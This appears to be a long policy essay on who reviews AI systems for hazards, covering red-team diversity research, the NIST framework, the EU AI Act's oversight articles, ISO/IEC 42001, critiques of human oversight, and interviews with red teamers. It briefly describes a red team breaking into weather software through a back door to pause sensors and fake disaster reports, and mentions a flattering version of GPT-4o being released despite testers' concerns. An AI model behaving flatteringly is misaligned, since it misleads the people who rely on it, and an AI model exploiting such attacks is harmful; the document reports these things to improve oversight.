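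The exercise had a sensible way to limit the delay. Two people judged each conversation separately and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings differed by at least two points on a four-point scale, a third person read both explanations and gave her own verdict, and the researchers kept all three judgments. Most of these arbitrators partly agreed with each side, which suggests that they weighed the reasons rather than simply choosing a side. A team looking for hazards could similarly have members make separate lists and require a written reason for removing any item. Members would then need to agree only on what to do about a hazard, and one reported by a single member could not be dropped just because nobody else supported it in a meeting.

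None of these studies directly tests whether diverse teams find more bias and risk. To test this, an experimenter would give an AI system with known faults to diverse and less diverse teams of the same size, with equal time and similar skill. She would count the faults on each member's private list and on the team's final list, and record how serious each member thought they were. The private lists would show whether members missed different faults, and comparing them with the final list would show how many the team had dropped. Scoring severity separately would help distinguish reviewers who notice more faults from those who judge faults more harshly.

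### Other ways to find the same hazards

An organisation might get the same benefit without changing who is on the team. In Cowgill's experiment, biased predictions mostly came from flawed training data, and better data produced the largest improvement. Engineers who received better data also worked longer and responded more to incentives, and these changes in behaviour accounted for a third of the benefit. If a hiring model is unfair because its training data left out most women, collecting the missing data will probably do more than changing the mix of engineers, although someone first has to notice that the data are incomplete.

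Reminders and training had more mixed effects. Engineers who received a simple reminder about bias wrote more accurate programs, mainly because their errors became less scattered rather than less biased. The technical paper reduced bias when engineers understood it. But most did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

A good checklist might help more. Suppose that a list of known problems for screen-reader users raises a type A reviewer's chance of noticing each hard hazard from 5 to 30 per cent. Three As with the checklist would find about 83 of the 100 hazards, slightly more than two As and a B without one. A type B reviewer is the obvious person to write the list. A company with 50 products could reasonably pay a few such people to write and update a checklist instead of putting a type B reviewer on every team. The checklist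 would not cover problems that are new or specific to one product.

The Google exercise offers some evidence that instructions can direct people's attention. Weidinger and colleagues grouped its conversations by subject and compared them with two earlier exercises that had given red teamers more freedom. The groups about gender bias and racism made up 42 per cent of the Google sample, against 6 per cent of a sample from Anthropic and 3 per cent of one from a public contest at the hacker convention DEF CON. The exercises used different people and models, but a gap that large is probably due in good part to the instructions.

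The same comparison included 3,165 real conversations in which ordinary users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. Thirty per cent were about advice and recommendations, a subject that made up about 1 per cent of the Google sample and even less of the other two. Users may have flagged many of these conversations because the chatbot was unhelpful rather than dangerous. Even so, red teamers of any background seem to spend little time on the ordinary requests that go wrong for other users. A company that already has a red team may learn more from watching 100 customers than from adding red teamers with a different background.

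Specialist knowledge is another substitute for demographic variety, and for some hazards it is clearly the better choice. A nurse of any ethnicity is more likely than a random member of the public to notice that a chatbot has recommended a dangerous dose. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which medical professionals on a red team identified clinical risks that technical staff had missed. In the Google exercise, medical questions also went to medical professionals and questions about public affairs went to fact-checkers, but the exercise did not measure how much better they were than anyone else.

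Language models could be a cheap replacement for human reviewers because they can imitate any number of them. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four small models could predict the safety judgements of people from different cultures. On the one dataset that covered all four cultural groups, the models did not consistently do better than always answering "unsafe". These models were far weaker than the best ones now available, so stronger models may do better. The researchers had more success training two models to identify items on which cultures were likely to disagree. A company could use such a model to decide which outputs to send to a wider range of people, and spend less on outputs that nearly everyone would judge the same way.

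All these methods work best when an organisation already has some idea of what could go wrong. The insurance company, for example, could recruit a suitable reviewer for each hazard on its list, from an engineer to a disabled applicant. Such a team would be diverse in discipline and experience, but not necessarily in sex and ethnicity. Because the list determines who joins, the team could share the blind spots of whoever wrote it. The company could guard against that by also inviting a few people with no connection to any item on the list, such as applicants whom the tool had rejected. It could show them the list only after asking what had happened to them.

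## What laws and standards ask for, and what organisations do

In the United States, NIST recommends diverse review teams in a voluntary AI framework, but the White House has told NIST to remove the references to diversity. In the European Union, human oversight of AI is becoming a legal duty, though companies that sell or use tools such as CV rankers have until December 2027 to comply.

| Rule | Status | Human oversight | Who reviews |
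|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Organisations define roles, and assess and document how oversight works | A diverse team informs decisions about risk |
| EU AI Act | Law, with most duties for high-risk systems still to come | Developers make oversight possible, and users of the system assign capable people to it | Voluntary codes may encourage diverse development teams |
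| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, but auditors can certify compliance | Organisations choose controls and justify the ones they leave out | Staff must be competent for their roles |

### The NIST framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, the year after its guidance on bias. The *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the recommended outcomes under four functions. *Govern* covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, *map* covers the context in which it will use an AI system, *measure* covers testing, and *manage* covers what it does about the risks it finds. Organisations may pick the outcomes that suit them, and NIST says the framework's actions are not a checklist.

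One of NIST's outcomes, GOVERN 3.1, is that decisions about AI risk are "informed by a diverse team". NIST lists demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds as examples of diversity, so a company whose team was diverse in only one of these ways could reasonably claim to comply. NIST reasons that diverse teams share ideas and assumptions more openly, which gives them more chances to notice problems. Experiments partly support this, but none has directly tested whether diverse teams find more risks.

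GOVERN 3.1 calls for decisions to be "informed" by the team but does not give the team a vote, so decision-makers can reject its advice. Another outcome makes executives responsible for decisions about risk.

Two NIST outcomes deal with oversight. Under GOVERN 3.2, an organisation has policies defining who does what when people work with or oversee an AI system. Under MAP 3.5, it has defined, assessed and documented its oversight processes. An employer could probably meet both with a short document stating who reads a hiring tool's ranking and when that person may depart from it. NIST calls for the process to be assessed but sets no standard of performance, so the employer could satisfy the wording whether its recruiter catches two errors in ten or eight.

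Mapping context comes closest to the socio-technical argument. NIST warns that people responsible for one part of developing or using an AI system often cannot see the other parts. It therefore asks organisations to write down the system's purpose, users, setting and underlying assumptions, and then decide whether to go ahead. An insurance company that did this for its ranking tool might discover that its recruiter has time to read only the first page. NIST also wants organisations to show how a system performs in conditions like those of its intended use, which a test on clean CV texts would not do.

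### The instruction to remove diversity

On 23 July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, which tells NIST to remove mentions of climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, copy in the AGORA policy database). *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

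NIST could carry out the instruction narrowly by deleting "demographics" from GOVERN 3.1 and rewording the heading of GOVERN 3, which refers to workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. GOVERN 3.1 would still call for a team that is diverse in discipline and experience. NIST could instead delete the whole GOVERN 3 category, but that would also remove the outcome on oversight roles. The instruction does not mention bias or fairness, which organisations are supposed to evaluate under a separate outcome.

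NIST has made a similar edit before. Two drafts of its digital identity guidelines used the word "equity" more than 30 times, and the final version did not use it, according to Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025).

NIST appears not to have released a revised framework by the end of September 2026, a little over 14 months after the instruction. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says that version 1.0 "is being revised", and NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) has a similar notice citing the White House plan. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a companion document on critical infrastructure. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its original name. For now, organisations that follow version 1.0 are using a text that includes GOVERN 3.1.

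The administration's stated reasons are mostly about chatbots. The plan calls for free speech in AI and for government-purchased systems that reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas". President Trump announced that "we are getting rid of woke", as Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* reports. An order he signed the same day described diversity, equity and inclusion as part of "an existential threat to reliable AI", according to Michigan Public (2025). These reasons have little bearing on who should sit on a review team, because someone who agrees that chatbots have a political slant could still think that a hospital should ask nurses and patients to review its sepsis model.

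*America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), a commentary that predates the instruction, makes a more relevant case. It objects to the framework's emphasis on equity, but also calls the framework "broad to the point of uselessness". The framework recommends, for example, discussing trade-offs with trade associations, researchers, environmental groups, end users and affected communities. The commentary also argues that the framework is less voluntary than it looks. A Colorado law signed in 2024 used it as a standard for companies' risk management, and a privacy group cited it in a complaint against OpenAI.

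This is a fair criticism of turning the framework into law. A company can pick from a long list of suggestions, but once a legislature makes the list a legal standard, the company can't be sure which suggestions it can safely skip. Removing references to diversity, misinformation and climate change would do little to solve that problem, because the list would still be nearly as long.

Critics of the instruction focus on bias. In the Federation of American Scientists' *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues (2025) write that AI bias is proven and measurable. They argue that failing to address it exposes people, including those in rural communities, to unfair treatment in healthcare, housing and hiring. They also expect that neglecting bias will reduce trust and slow the adoption of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Order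 Against Woke AI Will Create Real Harm* says the administration confuses acknowledging bias with ideological distortion. R Street Institute's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* supports much of the Action Plan but sees a risk of government overreach in the order on "woke" AI.

There is strong evidence that AI systems can be biased, which is a reason to measure bias. This evidence does not establish the assumption behind GOVERN 3.1 that a demographically diverse team would find more of it. Neither side has said much about that assumption.

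Businesses mostly want the framework left unchanged. In February 2026, ten trade groups for banks, carmakers, technology firms and other industries wrote to the Commerce Secretary to defend it, according to Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026). They said it gives their members a common language and common standards. Lobbyists told Axios they worried that a broad rewrite would waste the money companies had spent on compliance and prompt states to write their own versions. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, advises that companies that want to keep protecting against the deleted risks may have to supplement the framework themselves.

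### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. In the hiring example, the vendor is the provider and the insurance company is the deployer.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely on the output too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

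Warning users is a weak remedy for automation bias. In the European Commission's own experiment, professionals who had been warned about a biased model relied on it as much as others relied on a fair one. A vendor could display a similar warning and say that it had dealt with automation bias. However, Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator would have grounds to ask for proof, such as the share of planted errors that trial users caught. The Act does not specify such a measure.

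The strictest rule in Article 14 concerns systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 60 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, 36 per cent of false matches will get past both. If the same misleading resemblances fool both checkers, as many as 60 per cent could get through, the same as with one checker.

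Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems to present a risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace.

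Several of these duties match conditions that seem to matter in field studies, particularly authority. But Article 26 sets no limit on how many cases an overseer has to review. A company could appoint a trained recruiter, give her full power to override the tool, and then send her 400 applications a day. A regulator might decide that "support" includes enough time, though the company could dispute this. An analyst could use the logs to check the overrides for bias.

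Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They then send the results to a regulator. The assessment is a little like the start of a hazard analysis, and it centres on the context in which the system will be used.

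The duty applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. The imaginary insurance company would therefore have to assess a model that sets health premiums, but not the one that ranks its job applicants. The Act's introduction suggests that deployers could consult affected groups, but Article 27 does not require it. Article 95 mentions diverse teams as something that voluntary codes of conduct might promote.

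These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, and the EU postponed the duties in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Nobody yet knows how companies will comply, or whether regulators will check more than the paperwork.

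### A standard for management

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It works much like the older standards for quality and information security. The organisation sets a policy, assesses its risks and its systems' effects on people, chooses controls from a list, checks whether they work, and corrects what doesn't. One control is a procedure for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system.

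An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate covers the management process and does not show that any particular model is safe or fair. A company could follow its procedure, record a serious concern, decide to accept the risk, and keep its certificate. The standard is still useful to an outsider, because the procedure should leave a record of who raised the concern and who accepted the risk.

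### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be able to override the algorithm, and others required meaningful human involvement. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and bring in their own biases.

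He then made the political argument that human oversight could protect the institution more than the public. If lawmakers believe that a human will catch the errors, they may approve an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected. When it does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who clicked "accept".

Suppose a city council would refuse a tool that wrongly denies benefits to 100 of every 1,000 applicants, but accepts it because the agency promises that an official will review every denial. If the official corrects 40 of the wrongful denials, 60 remain. Whether the public is worse off depends on how many applicants caseworkers wrongly denied before. If they wrongly denied 80 of every 1,000, the reviewed tool is an improvement, but if they wrongly denied 30, wrongful denials have doubled.

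Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Amsterdam did some of this with its welfare model, but its council of benefit recipients could only advise.

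One of several replies to Green is that overseers sometimes do help, as the Danish recruiters and the Colorado child protection teams probably did. This weakens his claim about what people can do, but it fits his remedy quite well, since he wants agencies to produce such results before they rely on oversight.

Another reply is that there are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other roles, such as giving reasons for a decision, treating the person affected with dignity, slowing a process down, and taking responsibility. A woman who has lost her benefits may want to explain her situation to someone, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. The three scholars think lawmakers should say which role the person is meant to fill, because someone who is good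 at one may be poor at another. This limits Green's argument to policies that promise accuracy, although most of the rules discussed here promise to reduce risk.

Johann Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, accepts that human overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions to allow for this. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, he suggests measures used in democratic government, such as collective decisions and limited terms of office. These would probably reduce the risk posed by a single tired or biased official, but they would cost more, and colleagues who see the same recommendation may still make the same mistake.

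Green showed that policies relied on human oversight without good evidence that it worked. He did not measure how many agencies would have dropped an algorithm if they had been unable to promise oversight, and the amount of harm the promise does depends on that number.

### What red teamers say about their work

Rules and standards describe what should happen to a reviewer's findings, while interviews give some idea of what happens in practice. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. The interviewees included staff at technology companies, outside contractors and university researchers. Only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

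Red teaming usually came late. Eleven participants said it started after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes happened just before the public release. By then, fixing a serious problem can be expensive and delay the launch. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that they should "let the blue team win". The blue team defends the system and often includes its developers.

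The clearest case involved weather-prediction software. The red team got into the system through a back door and paused the sensors that supplied its data. They also got it to produce fake reports of weather disasters, which managers at first thought might make good social media promotion. Once the managers understood what the attacks revealed, they were furious and ordered the team to stop testing. According to the tester, the defenders had no way to fix the weakness, which was in the system's design.

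Others had little chance of finding anything unexpected. One expert on a government project worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, checking whether the chatbot would produce them. A tester at a social media company said that his team discussed only the keywords it had been assigned. A company can use such lists to check whether it is breaking a known rule, but not to find harms that nobody has listed. An engineer at an online retailer said that her company did not want to be the least compliant in the industry, but aimed to be "the second least". She explained that regulators would go after the worst offender, and that stricter safety would spoil the product for customers.

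The participants also gave vague and inconsistent answers when Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect. Few used research on real users. A company developing a therapy chatbot consulted psychologists, but their expertise in psychology was not enough because they didn't know how people behave with a chatbot. The psychologists suggested standard questionnaires, which the company shortened because they confused or annoyed users.

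Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited some participants through other participants, who may have had similar complaints, and did not report the managers' side of each dispute. A manager might have stopped the weather tests because they were disrupting a live service. The testers also worked under Chinese content rules, which may explain the long lists of banned terms. But employees anywhere may find it hard to tell a manager that a product isn't ready, and Ren and colleagues review research describing similar pressures in other companies. Staff responsible for AI ethics struggled against launch deadlines and demands to express ethics in numbers, and reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on.

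### Who does the reviewing

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft Research argue that anyone who wants to understand red-teaming results should look at who does the work and under what conditions. Their essay draws on their earlier research and the history of social media moderation, and presents no new data.

Social media companies first asked their own engineers to decide which posts were harmful, and the engineers often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities received. Gillespie and colleagues think AI companies could repeat the mistake, because employees again choose which harms to look for. Companies can use contractors or volunteers instead, but contractors have less job security than employees. Volunteers bring more variety, and more than 2,000 people took part in a public contest in 2023, but they depend on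 the company's goodwill to get access and to have their results acted on. OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4, though most of them came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms.

It is also hard to judge a team's influence from its make-up. Ren and colleagues describe one project in which six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another in which the whole red team consisted of four part-time interns. At one company, managers gradually gave the job of checking AI-generated pornography to women after men left the team or complained that the work was affecting their lives. The managers thought women were less likely to quit. The women were there because they had less power to refuse, but an outsider who counted them might have thought a diversity policy had succeeded.

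Such work can harm the people who do it, and companies may not notice. Participants in China said they mostly had to look after their own mental health. Gillespie and colleagues add that organisers of a red-teaming event cannot conclude it was safe just because nobody used the therapists on call, since people may avoid help for fear of stigma. A tester who is exhausted or about to resign is also less likely to pursue an odd result, so poor working conditions can reduce what the team finds.

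### How findings get lost

A finding changes a product only if someone writes it up, the report reaches a person with authority over the release, and that person acts on it. The weather team's work broke down when managers stopped the tests. At OpenAI, testers' concerns about the flattering version of GPT-4o reached the people deciding on the release, who launched it anyway. Gillespie and colleagues note that it is unclear how many of the problems red teams find are ever fixed. Confidentiality agreements can also keep testers from telling anyone outside the company what they found.

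Losses at each step between finding a hazard and acting on it can easily outweigh the benefit of a better review team. Suppose reviewers write up 80 per cent of the hazards they find, three-quarters of those reports reach the decision-maker, and she acts on half of the reports she receives. Only 30 per cent of the hazards found then lead to a change.

| Change | Hazards found | Share that leads to a fix | Hazards fixed |
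|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 30% | 22 |
| A new reviewer with a different background | 81 | 30% | 24 |
| The decision-maker acts on three-quarters of reports | 73 | 45% | 33 |
| Both | 81 | 45% | 36 |

The percentages are invented, but they show why an organisation should check what happens to its existing reports before it recruits more reviewers. The calculation treats all hazards as equally serious, so it would undervalue the new reviewer if the eight extra hazards were the only ones that could kill someone.

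Banks have worked on this problem for longer. In 2011, American bank regulators told banks to subject their financial models to "effective challenge" by informed people who were independent enough to criticise them. The regulators said effective challenge depends on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. The weather team was competent, but it had no influence over its managers, who had strong incentives to end the tests. The US national bank regulator, the OCC (2026), has since given its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI, with separate sections on human control and independent challenge. A bank may need both overseers to check individual decisions and reviewers to question the whole system.

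Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming early, when a company can still change the design cheaply. They also want research on real users, both malicious and vulnerable, to guide what testers look for. Early testing would remove one reason to resist changes, but a manager with a deadline could still ignore the results. To address this more directly, a company could keep a list of serious findings, require a named executive to sign a written reason for each one it does not fix, and let the reviewers appeal to the board. An executive may hesitate to sign a decision to leave a serious flaw unfixed, such as one that lets an intruder switch off a system's sensors.

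A survey could establish how typical these accounts are. For each company in a random sample, researchers would need to know who reviewed its latest AI release, whether the reviewers could have stopped it, how often reviewers had stopped earlier releases, and what the reviewers had found. If 100 companies said that their reviewers had a veto, but reviewers had used it at only two, the other 98 might have had sound products or timid reviewers. The researchers could distinguish these cases by counting the serious faults that reviewers had reported and companies had left unfixed at release.
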